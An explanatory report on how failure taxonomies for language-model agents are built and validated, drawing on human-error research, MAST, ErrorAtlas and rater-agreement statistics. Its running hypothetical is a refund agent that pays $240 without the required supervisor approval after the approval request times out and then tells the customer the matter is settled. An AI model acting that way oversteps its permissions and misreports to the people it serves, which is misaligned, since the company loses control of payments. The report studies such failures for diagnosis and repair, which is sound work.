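# Failure Taxonomies for Language Models: How to Build and Validate Them with Lessons from Human Error Research

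## Human error classification and the standards for judging it

A failure taxonomy is a set of named, defined categories for the ways something goes wrong, with rules for sorting failures into them. Developers use such taxonomies to count the failures they see in language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, and to decide which failures to work on. Psychologists and accident investigators have sorted human errors this way for about half a century, and some of them also developed standards for judging such schemes.

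Suppose a company handles refunds with an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling other software, and requires a supervisor's approval for any refund above $200. A customer asks for a $240 refund for a broken lamp. The agent looks up the order and sends an approval request, which times out. The agent then pays the refund and tells the customer that everything is settled. Two engineers review the run. One labels it "tool error" because the approval request timed out, and the other labels it "rule broken" because the agent paid without approval.

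That label affects both the failure count and the repair. If the first engineer labels every run this month, the company's report will show an unreliable approval service, but if the second engineer does, it will show an agent that pays out money without permission. After "tool error", the work goes to whoever maintains the approval service, and after "rule broken", to whoever writes the agent's instructions and sets its permissions. The wrong label can leave the problem unfixed, since a more reliable approval service would not change what the agent does the next time a request fails.

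In air safety, Pounds and Isaac (2002) argue in *Development of an FAA-EUROCONTROL Technique for the Analysis of Human Error* that an unsafe act caused by a memory lapse probably needs a different remedy from one caused by wilful rule-breaking. Stroeve and colleagues (2023) explain in *SHIELD Human Factors Taxonomy and Database for Learning* that when an investigation stops at what the operator visibly did, the organisation blames and retrains somebody but leaves the design and the operation unchanged, so a similar occurrence can happen again.

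A *trace* records the messages, written reasoning, tool calls and tool results from one run of a model or agent. A *category* is a named class in a taxonomy. The *codebook* defines the categories, gives examples and sets rules for borderline cases. A *rater* is a person or model that reads cases and assigns them categories. The two engineers are raters without a codebook. A one-line rule for classifying a rule violation that follows a tool failure would end their disagreement, but it would not show which of them was right.

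A *failure* is a run, or part of one, that falls short of a standard set outside the run. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, borrows a definition from the researchers Senders and Moray, who counted an action as an error if the actor did not intend it, if it broke a set of rules, if an outside observer did not want it, or if it took the task or system outside accepted limits. He adds that many errors of quality have no good external standard. For example, typing a number into a formula where a cell reference belongs does not affect today's total but makes next year's more likely to be wrong. The $200 rule provides a clear standard for the refund. There may be no such standard for an agent's clumsy but working code, and without one, raters will disagree about whether anything failed before they consider what kind of failure it was.

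### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Much of the vocabulary of human error goes back to the cognitive psychologist Donald Norman. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend, and examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. In one example, a driver sets out for the fish store, and the route is the same as the route home except for one turn. The driver misses the turn and drives home instead.

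Norman wanted to explain such cases as well as name them. In his theory, memory holds organised units called schemas that can each run part of a practised sequence of actions. Many schemas are active at once, and one takes effect when its activation is high enough and the situation matches its trigger conditions closely enough. Slips can therefore arise in forming the intention, activating the schemas, or triggering them. Errors in forming the intention include mode errors, in which a person misjudges the state of the situation. In one experimental text editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while the program was in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and then removed the means of undoing the damage.

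The fish-store drive fits at least two entries in Norman's table. The habitual route may have captured control, or the schema for the turn may have been too weakly active to trigger. This overlap is consistent with Norman's view that most slips have several causes, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to give each case a single label.

Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, builds a broader classification from three questions about intention. The first is whether the person intended to act. If not, the movement was involuntary and does not count as an error. The second is whether the actions went as planned. If not, the person made a *slip*, a failure to carry out the plan correctly, or a *lapse*, a failure to remember it. The third is whether actions that went as planned achieved the desired result. If not, the plan was probably inadequate, and the error is a *mistake*.

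His medical examples illustrate the distinctions. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 makes a slip. A nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who adjusts an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney problems but uses the wrong formula makes a mistake. So does a junior doctor who leaves the dose unchanged because they do not know that kidney disease calls for a lower one.

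The nurse's late medication counts as a lapse only if the nurse forgot it, not if a colleague called the nurse away to another bed. The label therefore depends on the nurse's mental state, which the medication chart doesn't record. Even specialists can misplace the boundary between lapses and mistakes. In *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) credit Reason with a scheme in which both arise during planning. In Reason's own account, a lapse occurs when the plan is sound but the person forgets it afterwards. Raters using these two descriptions would classify the same forgotten step differently.

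### Rasmussen's three levels

Jens Rasmussen, who worked at the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, sorted behaviour by how much conscious control it takes. Panko recounts that the scheme came from fieldwork in which Rasmussen and a colleague, Jensen, watched highly experienced technicians find faults in electrical equipment. Much of the time the technicians relied on practised skills, such as using a voltmeter. When that was not enough, they applied rules they had learned over the years, the simplest being to check that the device was plugged in and switched on. When no rule fitted, they reasoned from what they knew about the device and about electronics in general. These are the skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based levels. Rasmussen's *Human errors* (1982) later related types of behaviour to mechanisms of error in industrial installations.

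The two classifications fit together fairly well. Baziuk, Rivera and Núñez Mc Leod (2014), in *Towards Human Factor Taxonomy with Cognitive Generic Terms*, report a mapping by the psychologist David O'Hare in which slips and lapses are always skill-based, while mistakes are rule-based or knowledge-based. Reason splits mistakes in the same way. People make rule-based mistakes when they think they know what they are doing but misapply a good rule, apply a bad one, or fail to apply a good one. They make knowledge-based mistakes in novel situations, when they are unsure what they are doing. The physician with the wrong formula made a rule-based mistake, and the junior doctor made a knowledge-based one. A dosing chart on the wall might help the physician, but it would do little for someone who does not know there is anything to look up.

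Rasmussen and Jensen were present while the work was being done, which most raters are not. Panko doubts that anyone can recover the level of an error from a finished spreadsheet, since a wrong formula looks the same whether its author misapplied a rule or reasoned badly from first principles. He also notes that the scheme suits experienced workers best, because novices have not yet learned many rules to misapply. A model's trace holds more information than a finished spreadsheet, but whether it holds enough to tell slips from mistakes is harder to establish.

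### Violations and the four levels of HFACS

Unlike the errors described so far, which people make while trying to do the right thing, a *violation* is a deliberate departure from a rule. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, distinguish two forms. Routine violations are habitual and tolerated by those in authority, as with the driver who always does 64 in a 55 mph zone and never gets a ticket. Exceptional violations are isolated, out of character and not condoned by anyone in authority, as when an otherwise ordinary driver does 105 on the same road. The distinction depends on whether the behaviour is typical of the person and whether management tolerates it, not on how severe the act is. A rater who codes a routine violation must therefore also look for the people higher in the organisation who are failing to enforce the rule.

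That step up the chain is the main idea of their system, HFACS. It builds on Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up. Some holes are active failures, such as a pilot's last wrong action. Others are latent failures, such as poor training or a bad roster, which can go unnoticed for weeks or longer before they contribute to an accident. Shappell and Wiegmann admired the model but complained that it never specified what the holes were. They drew up their categories from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents and later refined them with data from the Army, the Air Force and the civilian authorities.

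The result has four levels, and the January 1982 crash of an airliner into the Potomac River near Washington provides examples of each. Shappell and Wiegmann discuss the crash but don't fully code it, so the classifications in the right-hand column below are this report's, based on their definitions and the facts they give.

| Level | Categories | The Potomac crash |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors: skill-based, decision, perceptual. Violations: routine, exceptional | The captain continued the takeoff in icing conditions without enough thrust (decision error) |
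| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Adverse mental states, adverse physiological states, physical or mental limitations, crew resource mismanagement, poor personal readiness | The captain repeatedly rebuffed the first officer, who had said that the engine instruments looked abnormal (crew resource mismanagement) |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations, failure to correct a known problem, supervisory violations | The airline may have paired a domineering captain with a junior co-pilot (planned inappropriate operations) |
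| Organizational influences | Resource management, organizational climate, operational process | Training and staffing problems at the airline (resource management) |

The evidence is weaker for the lower rows of the table. The first two rows describe what happened in the cockpit. The crew pairing is Shappell and Wiegmann's suggestion, and they say that the official accident report did not specifically address it. The last row rests on a passing remark that the accident also involved training and manning issues. Once a rater has entered the four codes in a database, they all look equally well supported, and someone who counts "planned inappropriate operations" across hundreds of accidents cannot tell which entries were findings and which were guesses.

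HFACS allows several codes for one event, unlike the refund engineers' practice. Shappell and Wiegmann give more than one code to the 1972 crash of an airliner in the Florida Everglades, in which the crew became so absorbed in a burnt-out indicator light that nobody noticed the aircraft descending. The failure of attention was a skill-based error, and the failure to share out the work was crew resource mismanagement. A scheme with levels would let both engineers keep their labels, with the payment recorded as the act and the approval service's outage as a condition that preceded it. They could also record that the company had built an agent able to pay without approval.

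A taxonomy with more levels needs more rules for deciding which category an event belongs in. In HFACS, Shappell and Wiegmann code a pilot's breach of crew-rest regulations under personal readiness and reserve the violation category for acts in the cockpit. They code a visual illusion on a night approach as an adverse physiological state, and the pilot's wrong response to it as a perceptual error. Neither rule is obvious from the category names. Studies of how consistently raters apply HFACS have produced mixed results.

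### Internal validity, external validity and utility

Investigators needed a way to choose between the available schemes. Aviation researchers adopted standards from *Taxonomies of Human Performance* (1984), by the psychologists Edwin Fleishman and Marilyn Quaintance. O'Connor (2008) summarizes them clearly in *A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense*, a test of the American military's version of HFACS. *Internal validity* is the extent to which a taxonomy has a logical order and no more categories than it needs; novices can apply such a taxonomy reliably after little training. *External validity* is the extent to which it achieves what its makers designed it for, and *utility* is the extent to which it is useful and efficient.

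O'Connor writes that Beaubien and Baker used these standards in a 2002 review of eight aviation taxonomies. But Krokos and Baker (2005), in *Development of a Taxonomy of Causal Contributors for Use with ASAP Reporting*, say the review could not evaluate existing systems on these criteria because the systems' developers had published so little about how they built and analysed them. The later account deserves more weight because Baker also worked on the review.

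Following a 1991 paper by Fleishman and Mumford, Krokos and Baker say that internal validity includes agreement between raters, categories that do not overlap and leave nothing out, and statistical evidence that the items within a category belong together. They developed their own scheme for pilots who report incidents voluntarily, starting with about 300 causal factors from incident reports, textbooks and theories of error. Expert reviewers found the list unwieldy and full of near-duplicates, such as "ATC Communication Error" and "ATC Miscommunication" (ATC is air traffic control). Merging these brought the list down to 94. Pilots then sorted the 94 factors into folders and named the folders, and a statistical analysis of their sorting produced seven broad categories. This is good evidence that the categories match how pilots think about errors, which should help pilots use them. It is weaker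 evidence about how the errors come about, since pilots could share a mistaken theory.

A taxonomy's external validity depends on the purpose it is used for, so the same taxonomy can be valid for one user and not for another. Panko gives the example of designers, who need to separate errors that call for different remedies, and courts, which need distinctions that help them assign responsibility. A taxonomy can also fail when it is applied to a new field. O'Connor and his colleagues analysed 263 diving mishaps with the US Navy's error classification and found no uses of the crew resource management category, a term that aviators use every day but Navy divers do not.

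O'Connor turned the standard into a measurement by comparing trainee investigators' codes for an accident with a reference set that two experienced psychologists had agreed on. This test is practical and probably the best available when nobody can observe the true cause. However, the reference set is itself a judgement made with the same categories, so if the categories are badly drawn, experts and trainees can make the same mistakes.

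The remaining standard, utility, is whether the scheme helps people communicate, uses their time well, solves practical problems and wins acceptance. Beaubien and Baker (2003) say in *Toward a Generalized Human Factors Taxonomy for Classifying ASAP Incident Reports* that airlines will not use a tool that does not help them solve problems. Krokos and Baker thought HFACS was too coarse to meet this standard, because its categories did not identify specific operational problems or suggest remedies. Utility also depends on training time. O'Connor mentions HFACS studies that gave raters between 10 and 16 hours of instruction, which a safety office may find hard to spare.

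A classification scheme can be useful without a theory of the mind. British railways long collected reports of trains passing signals at danger. Reason describes how sorting these reports by location showed that a small number of signals accounted for a very large share of the cases. This suggested that badly placed or hard-to-see signals were more of a problem than error-prone drivers. Location is a very shallow category, but sorting by it identified signals that engineers could move.

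### Why agreement is not enough

Consistent use is the easiest of these requirements to measure. It is not sufficient, but it is necessary for counting. If one rater finds twelve cases of a failure and another finds twenty-five in the same traces, then a fall from twenty-five to twelve after a repair may only reflect a change of rater. Beaubien and Baker conclude that without reliable classification nobody can draw valid conclusions from the combined data, and Panko considers a taxonomy a failure if different people cannot apply it reliably. That judgment seems right for anyone who reports numbers, though it may be too harsh for an engineer who reads traces only for ideas about what to investigate.

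Suppose, though, that the refund company collects forty runs in which the agent paid the wrong amount. Its codebook has two categories, "paid too much" and "paid too little", and raters decide by comparing the payment with the amount due. Two raters work separately and agree on all forty runs, putting twenty-five in the first category and fifteen in the second. An engineer then reads the twenty-five overpayments. In twelve of them the agent paid twice, because the first payment went through but its confirmation never arrived. In eight it used an out-of-date price list. In five it refunded a whole order when the customer had returned one item. These three causes need different repairs, and the count of twenty-five doesn't help the engineer identify any of them, even though the raters agreed on it perfectly. The same two categories would be adequate for an accountant who wants to know whether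 the company is losing money by overpaying or keeping money it owes.

Omissions are a standard example in human error research of errors that look the same but can have different causes. Almost any two raters can agree that someone left out a step, but Reason lists four points at which an omission can arise: the person never planned the step, planned it and forgot, dropped it while carrying out the sequence, or failed to notice its absence when checking. Norman objected to schemes that sort errors into omission, commission and substitution for the same reason. He thought they didn't help explain the underlying mechanisms.

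Error categories are more useful when they differ in more than name, for example in how often people catch the errors. Panko reports a study by Allwood, who had students work through mathematical problems and recorded 327 errors as they made them. Six in ten were errors of execution, such as a wrong calculation, and the students caught 83% of those unprompted. Skipped steps made up only 9% of the errors, but the students caught none of them. Each kind made up 29% of the errors left in the finished work.

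## How language-model failure taxonomies are built

Researchers build failure taxonomies for language models in two main ways. Some read failed runs, write down what went wrong and group the descriptions into categories. Others start from an account of how the system works, such as a cycle of perceiving, planning and acting, and create a category for each part that can fail. Many projects combine the two, as Shappell and Wiegmann did for human error when they took the layers of HFACS from Reason's theory and filled them in from accident records.

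### Grounded theory

The usual data-first method is grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in 1967. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three stages. In open coding, the analyst attaches short descriptive labels to what happens in each document. In axial coding, they link those labels across documents, for example by cause or consequence, and group them into categories. In theoretical coding, they combine the categories into an account of the whole phenomenon. An analyst who only wants a set of categories can stop after axial coding.

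Suppose an engineer at the refund company wants a taxonomy of the agent's failures. She describes each of thirty failed runs in her own words, without a fixed list, writing descriptions such as "paid after the approval request timed out", "paid without asking for approval", and "told the customer the refund was complete when the payment had failed". She compares each description with the earlier ones. The first two both involve an unapproved payment, so she has to decide whether to merge them. Merging gives her a category that is easy to count, but it loses the difference between an agent that ignores the rule and one that abandons it when a service fails, which may need different repairs. She can't decide from the traces alone, because the answer depends on what she wants the taxonomy for.

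She then writes up her decisions as a codebook and reads more runs. She looks for runs unlike the ones she has read, perhaps with larger refunds or other tools, which grounded theorists call theoretical sampling. She keeps revising the codebook until she finds no new categories in new runs, a point they call *saturation*.

Finally, she freezes the codebook and recodes every run with it, including those she read at the start. If she let the definition of "unapproved payment" widen in June, the June count could rise even though the agent hadn't changed. *AgentRx* (2026), a study of agent failures, followed this order, and its annotators coded one whole set of traces under the frozen definitions.

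Saturation is weaker evidence of completeness than it seems. If a failure occurs in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance that *n* randomly chosen runs contain no example of it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a failure that occurs in one run in fifty, the chance of seeing none in twenty runs is 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 67%. Twenty runs without a new category are therefore little evidence that the taxonomy covers failures that rare. Even 150 runs have about a 22% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in a hundred. The calculation assumes that the reader recognises the failure when it appears.

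Lu and colleagues turned saturation into an explicit rule. Their program, AutoTraceGT, uses language models for all three stages of coding and counts the categories it adds in each round of traces. It stops when that number stays below a set threshold for two rounds in a row. Other researchers can check this rule, unlike a reader's sense of having seen enough. But the program merges a new category into an existing one whenever it finds a compatible match, which lowers the count. A program that merged less readily could need more rounds before stopping on the same traces. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is not identical to saturation as grounded theorists understand it.

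Saturation also depends on how detailed the categories are. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that their broad categories settled relatively quickly, but they expect new domains to reveal more fine-grained types. A builder who reports saturation should therefore say which level of categories has stopped changing.

### MAST, a taxonomy built by hand

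The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, is a full example of the method. A multi-agent system is a group of language-model agents that exchange messages to complete a task, often in assigned roles. Cemri, Pan and colleagues built MAST in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), starting with 150 traces from five frameworks for building or running such systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, with agents acting in roles such as programmer and reviewer. HyperAgent works on existing software, AppWorld simulates everyday services such as email and shopping, and AG2 is a general framework that the researchers used for mathematics problems.

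Six experts labelled the failures they saw, compared them across systems, wrote notes and drew up an initial set of categories. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. They can't have read every line closely, because each trace got roughly 50 minutes in total if they divided the traces evenly, or about eight minutes from each expert if all six read everything.

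The experts stopped looking for new failure modes when further analysis revealed none, but the taxonomy continued to change. In each of three rounds, three experts separately labelled five of the traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the taxonomy. They could reword definitions and add, remove or merge categories. They reported a final kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They also tried the finished taxonomy on two new frameworks, then used a language model to label a larger set of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

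MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups. The table lists nine of them, but each group total is the sum of the shares of all the modes in that group.

| Group | Failure mode | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues (44.2%) | Step repetition | An agent needlessly repeats steps it has completed | 15.7% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents do not recognise when they should stop | 12.4% |
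| | Disobey task specification | An agent does not keep to the task's constraints or requirements | 11.8% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.4%) | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's actions do not follow from its reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds with unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
| | Information withholding | An agent does not pass on information that others need | 0.85% |
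| Task verification (23.5%) | Incorrect verification | An agent checks the work inadequately | 9.1% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Agents leave out some or all of the checking | 8.2% |
| | Premature termination | Agents stop before they have met the objectives | 6.2% |

The 14 shares add up to about 100%, so they appear to be proportions of all recorded failures, not of traces. One trace can have several labels. For example, of 100 ChatDev runs with Qwen2.5-Coder, 96 contained step repetition and 94 contained a failure to recognise when to stop.

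Some boundaries between categories are hard to draw. In one trace, a phone agent doesn't tell its supervisor what format the username needs, and the logins keep failing. Cemri and colleagues use this to illustrate information withholding, but the supervisor also failed to ask for clarification. In another case, ChatDev's reviewers approved a chess program that compiled but did not follow the rules of chess. Cemri and colleagues count this as incomplete verification, but a rater could also defend "incorrect verification", since the reviewers did check the program, but for the wrong thing.

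The method assumes that the 150 traces resemble those people will later want to classify, and that readers can see failures in a trace without being steered by their expectations. Cemri and colleagues write that grounded theory let the failure modes emerge from the data, but the readers' aims also influenced the categories. They concentrated on failures that better system design, coordination or checking might reduce, and named the largest group "system design issues". Another team could have classed step repetition as a model limitation instead.

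### ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas, the automated route

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, used a language model to read and group wrong answers. Their method, ErrorMap, turns a set of wrong answers into a taxonomy. They applied it to 83 models and 35 datasets to produce a taxonomy called ErrorAtlas.

The first stage deals with one wrong answer at a time. The analyst model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, receives the question, the wrong answer, a reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer requires and checks the wrong answer against each requirement, quoting evidence. It then identifies the first major error, summarizes it, and gives it a short title. For example, when asked what the drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named the active ingredient and explained the drug's use, but omitted the inactive ingredients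 listed in the reference answer. The analyst model titled this error "Omission of Required Ingredient List".

In the second stage, the model forms categories from the titles alone. It reads a batch of titles with their frequencies, proposes categories and writes a description of each. It revises the list as it reads more batches and checks the final list for overlap. It then assigns each title to one category and can repeat the process within a category to create subcategories.

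For ErrorAtlas, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in all. Processing them took about three hours, while experts spent more than 120 hours reading MAST's 150 traces. The process produced 17 main categories. By the reported shares, the most common are "missing required element" (15.6%), "specification misinterpretation" (11.5%) and "logical reasoning error" (9.1%). Another list in the paper, also described as ordered from most to least common, puts logical reasoning first, possibly because the two rankings weight the datasets differently.

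The prompts determine much of the taxonomy's shape. They allow at most 25 categories, rule out vague ones such as "Other" when a model draws up the list, and require each name to identify a skill that the evaluated model lacked. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues note that some wrong answers come from noise in the dataset, but a list of missing skills has no obvious place for a bad question or an overly strict reference answer. For example, GPT-4o's reply about what Tasmar contains might have satisfied someone who asked that question.

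They validated the result in several ways, mostly using a second language model as the judge. In the coverage test, 95.2% of the errors fit a named category. This shows that the categories are broad enough to cover most errors, but it is weaker evidence that they describe those errors well, since "missing required element" could apply to almost any incomplete answer.

To test accuracy, they showed the judge an error with its assigned category and another category chosen at random, and asked which fitted better. The judge chose the assigned one 92% of the time. But a random alternative is usually easy to reject, so a high score is compatible with a lot of confusion between neighbouring categories, such as "logical reasoning error" and "incomplete reasoning". Suppose an error fitted two of the 17 categories equally well. The second category would be the alternative in only one test in 16, and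 the judge would still pick the assigned one in half of those tests, so its expected score would be about 97%.

The most informative tests repeated the analysis. After rewording the first-stage prompt, the researchers compared 100 pairs of old and new error titles by hand. The two titles named different errors in 25% of pairs, and overlapped or differed in specificity in the rest. The titles used to build the taxonomy therefore depend partly on the prompt's wording.

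They also rebuilt the whole taxonomy with a 15% sample and reworded prompts, and found counterparts for 15 of the 17 categories. When they used a smaller model and a 5% sample, they found counterparts for only nine, and none for factual errors. Since both the model and the sample changed, this test cannot show which caused the drop. Some matches in the larger rebuild are loose, such as "naming/symbol error" with "data retrieval or lookup error". The common categories seem fairly stable, but the rarer ones are less certain.

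One check compared ErrorMap's categories with human ones. The MMLU-Pro team, which built the test of knowledge and reasoning, had already sorted GPT-4o's errors by hand. ErrorMap produced five categories for the same dataset, with a similar distribution of errors. This similarity is better evidence than using one model to check another's labels, though it covers a single dataset.

The automated route assumes that the analyst model can find the first important error and that a short title preserves what matters about it. ErrorMap also needs answers that show some working, so the study left out many tasks where a model gives only a label. Other teams have automated different parts of the process. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) used five language models to code research agents' failures into a running codebook, within a process shared with human researchers.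 *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* presents a program that creates a new set of failure codes for each domain and agent system, with no codes written by hand.

### Starting from a theory of the process

A theory-first builder chooses the main categories before reading the failures. The theory may be quite simple. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) first divides failures among planning, carrying out the task and producing the response, then derives finer categories from 104 failed runs. *TRAIL* (2025) divides failures into reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution, and supports many of its categories with earlier research. *AgentDebug* sorts failures by the part of the agent where they occur, such as memory, reflection, planning or action.

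*OSReward* (2026) defines such categories for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In a perception error, the agent misreads or overlooks something on the screen. In a reasoning-and-planning error, it sees the situation correctly but forms a bad plan. In an action error, it carries out a sound plan incorrectly, for example by clicking in the wrong place. In a memory error, it loses or misuses earlier information. The category "others" covers failures that the agent did not cause.

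The categories in this approach exist before anyone has seen an example, so they can include rare types of failure from the start. Researchers can also compare agents that do very different work, provided that the agents all perceive, plan and act in some recognisable sense.

However, the theory has to be right about the parts, and the trace has to show which part failed. If the agent paid the unapproved $240 refund because it misread the timeout as an approval, it made a perception error. If it knew that it had no approval and decided to pay anyway, it made a planning error. If it had lost track of the $200 rule, it made a memory error. The payment would be the same in all three cases, so a rater couldn't identify the error from the payment alone. Raters who see only what someone did have the same difficulty applying Reason's distinction between slips, lapses and mistakes.

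Failures can also occur between the parts of an agent. Lu and colleagues compared AutoTraceGT's categories for three test environments with human-made ones from the same research as *AgentDebug*. AutoTraceGT recovered between 74% and 91% of the human categories, according to a language-model judge. It also found cases in which an agent announced a change of plan and never carried it out. Lu and colleagues argue that no single part of the agent can account for this, because the failure lies between planning and action. Such failures may not be rare, since a similar category in MAST, reasoning-action mismatch, is the second most common of its 14 modes. A theory-first builder could add a category for these failures, but probably only after seeing them in traces.

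### How the builders' choices shape the categories

The choice of systems strongly affects which failures look common. ChatDev and MetaGPT supplied 760 of MAST's 1,642 traces, while HyperAgent, AppWorld and OpenManus supplied only 30 each. With the same Qwen model, agents failed to recognise when to stop in 94 of 100 ChatDev runs but in only three of 100 MetaGPT runs. A collection with fewer ChatDev runs would give that failure a smaller share, even if every system behaved the same. Cemri and colleagues left out closed commercial systems such as Manus because they could not get full traces. MAST's shares therefore describe a particular set of open-source systems, running on models that developers have since replaced.

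Tasks matter in the same way. Of the 35 datasets behind ErrorAtlas, 14 are parts of a single benchmark for calling software functions and eight are medical. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that logical reasoning errors made up 35% of all errors on three demanding tests of knowledge, science and mathematics, compared with 9% across ErrorAtlas as a whole. Missing elements made up 8% on those tests and 16% overall. A developer who used the overall figures to set priorities for a mathematics model would probably work on the wrong problem first.

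Most builders study only failed runs, so they cannot tell which errors are associated with failure and may mistake ordinary imperfections for reasons a run failed. Pitre and colleagues built their taxonomy from 3,211 failed discussions between agents, then looked for the same errors in 500 discussions that had reached the right answer. They found at least one error in 91% of the successful discussions. Reasoning errors are a legitimate category, but they appeared in 35% of both groups, so their presence did not distinguish failure from success. Persistent wrong framing, in which agents keep to a mistaken view of the problem, appeared in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes.

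A taxonomy's purpose affects how its builders divide failures into categories. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, wanted to improve the software around an agent without changing the agent. They borrowed a model from automated planning that breaks a task into smaller steps, and used it to find the first step that failed in each of 142 traces. For an airline booking, they separated deciding whether the rules allow a change from making the change, because errors in the two need different remedies. They matched five of their six failure modes with changes to the surrounding software, but had no direct remedy of that kind for the sixth, failure to follow the user's instructions.

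Applying each taxonomy to the unapproved refund makes these differences clearer. The labels in the last column follow from the published definitions, though none of the builders considered this case.

| Taxonomy | Basis of the categories | Probable label for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| MAST, by Cemri and colleagues | Failures that better system design might reduce | Disobey task specification, under system design issues |
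| ErrorAtlas, by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | Skills missing from wrong answers | Tool/API usage error |
| Aegis, by Song and colleagues | Failed steps that changes to the software might prevent | Domain rule violation |
| *OSReward* | Stages of operating a computer | Perception, planning or memory error, depending on why the agent paid |

The Aegis label is probably the most useful to the company's engineers, since the remedy that goes with it is to have the software check the rule. It would help them less in choosing which of two models keeps better track of instructions.

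Builders also decide when to stop dividing categories. ErrorMap has its limit of 25, and the program in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies* produces between 15 and 30 codes. Pitre and colleagues set six broad categories in advance, let a language model propose narrower ones from the traces, and subdivided any that contained more than 600 distinct labels. Subdividing by number of labels keeps the categories manageable, but it gives the finest detail to the failures with the most recorded variants. If the refund company used such a rule, it might have several categories for badly worded apologies and a single category for all payments to the wrong person.

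## How agreement between raters is measured

Researchers usually support a taxonomy with a single agreement figure, such as the kappa of 0.88 that Cemri and colleagues gave for MAST. Such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which measure the researchers used, how common each category was and how many cases the raters read. Two raters can agree on 94% of traces but have a kappa of 0.37 and disagree about most of the traces that either of them flagged as showing a given failure.

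### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of cases to which two raters give the same label. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research, considers it a useful baseline. But raters can score well on it even if they ignore the cases. Suppose two raters each answer "yes" to a random 80% of cases. They will both say yes to about 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both say no to about 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they will agree on about 68%.

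*Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes from the University of York, has an example in which agreement is also 68%, but no higher than expected by chance. The notes also criticise a review in which a panel judged whether a group of caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of panel members agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of cases. Tossing coins would have produced 50% agreement, and chance agreement would have been higher if the panel tended to call operations appropriate.

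The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to deal with this. It applies when two raters each give one label to the same set of cases:

κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *P*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Kilem Gwet's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* gives an example in which two raters sort 100 people into two categories. They agree on 75 people, 35 in the first category and 40 in the second, so *P*<sub>o</sub> is 0.75. Rater A uses the first category for 55 people and rater B for 40. If their choices were unrelated, they would both choose the first category with probability 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22 and the second with probability 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27, which makes *P*<sub>e</sub> 0.49. Kappa is therefore 0.26 / 0.51, or about 0.51, which means the raters achieved about half of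 the agreement possible beyond chance.

### Rare categories

The measures diverge when a failure category is rare, as many are. Suppose two raters check 100 of the refund agent's traces for unapproved payments. Each marks five traces, but they have only two in common.

| | B marks it | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks it | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| A does not | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

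The two raters agree on 94 of the 100 traces, 2 that both marked and 92 that neither marked. Each rater marked 5 traces, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.035 / 0.095, or about 0.37. If each rater had marked 50 traces and they had still disagreed on six, agreement would be 94%, but the expected agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.88.

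Agreement on positive cases is a more direct measure for the engineer who has to fix the payments. It is twice the number of shared marks divided by the total number of marks. Here that is 4 / 10, so when one rater marks a trace, the other has marked it only 40% of the time. Agreement on negative cases, calculated the same way, is 184 / 190, or 97%. *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) traces the idea of separating the two to a 1990 article by Cicchetti and Feinstein, and points out that no summary coefficient can answer every specific question about a reliability study.

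Percentage agreement can even rise when one rater does no work. If rater B never opened the traces and marked none of them, the two raters would agree on 95, one more than before, but kappa would be zero.

Cicchetti and Feinstein drew attention to cases where agreement is high but kappa is low, which statisticians now call the kappa paradox. An extreme case appears in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments. When two raters scored the form of summaries, exact agreement was 78.6% (22 of 28 items) and kappa was −0.11. These figures would result if both raters gave the top mark to nearly every summary, but one marked down two and the other marked down four different ones. The raters would then have agreed that most summaries were fine, but shown no sign that they could recognise the same weak ones.

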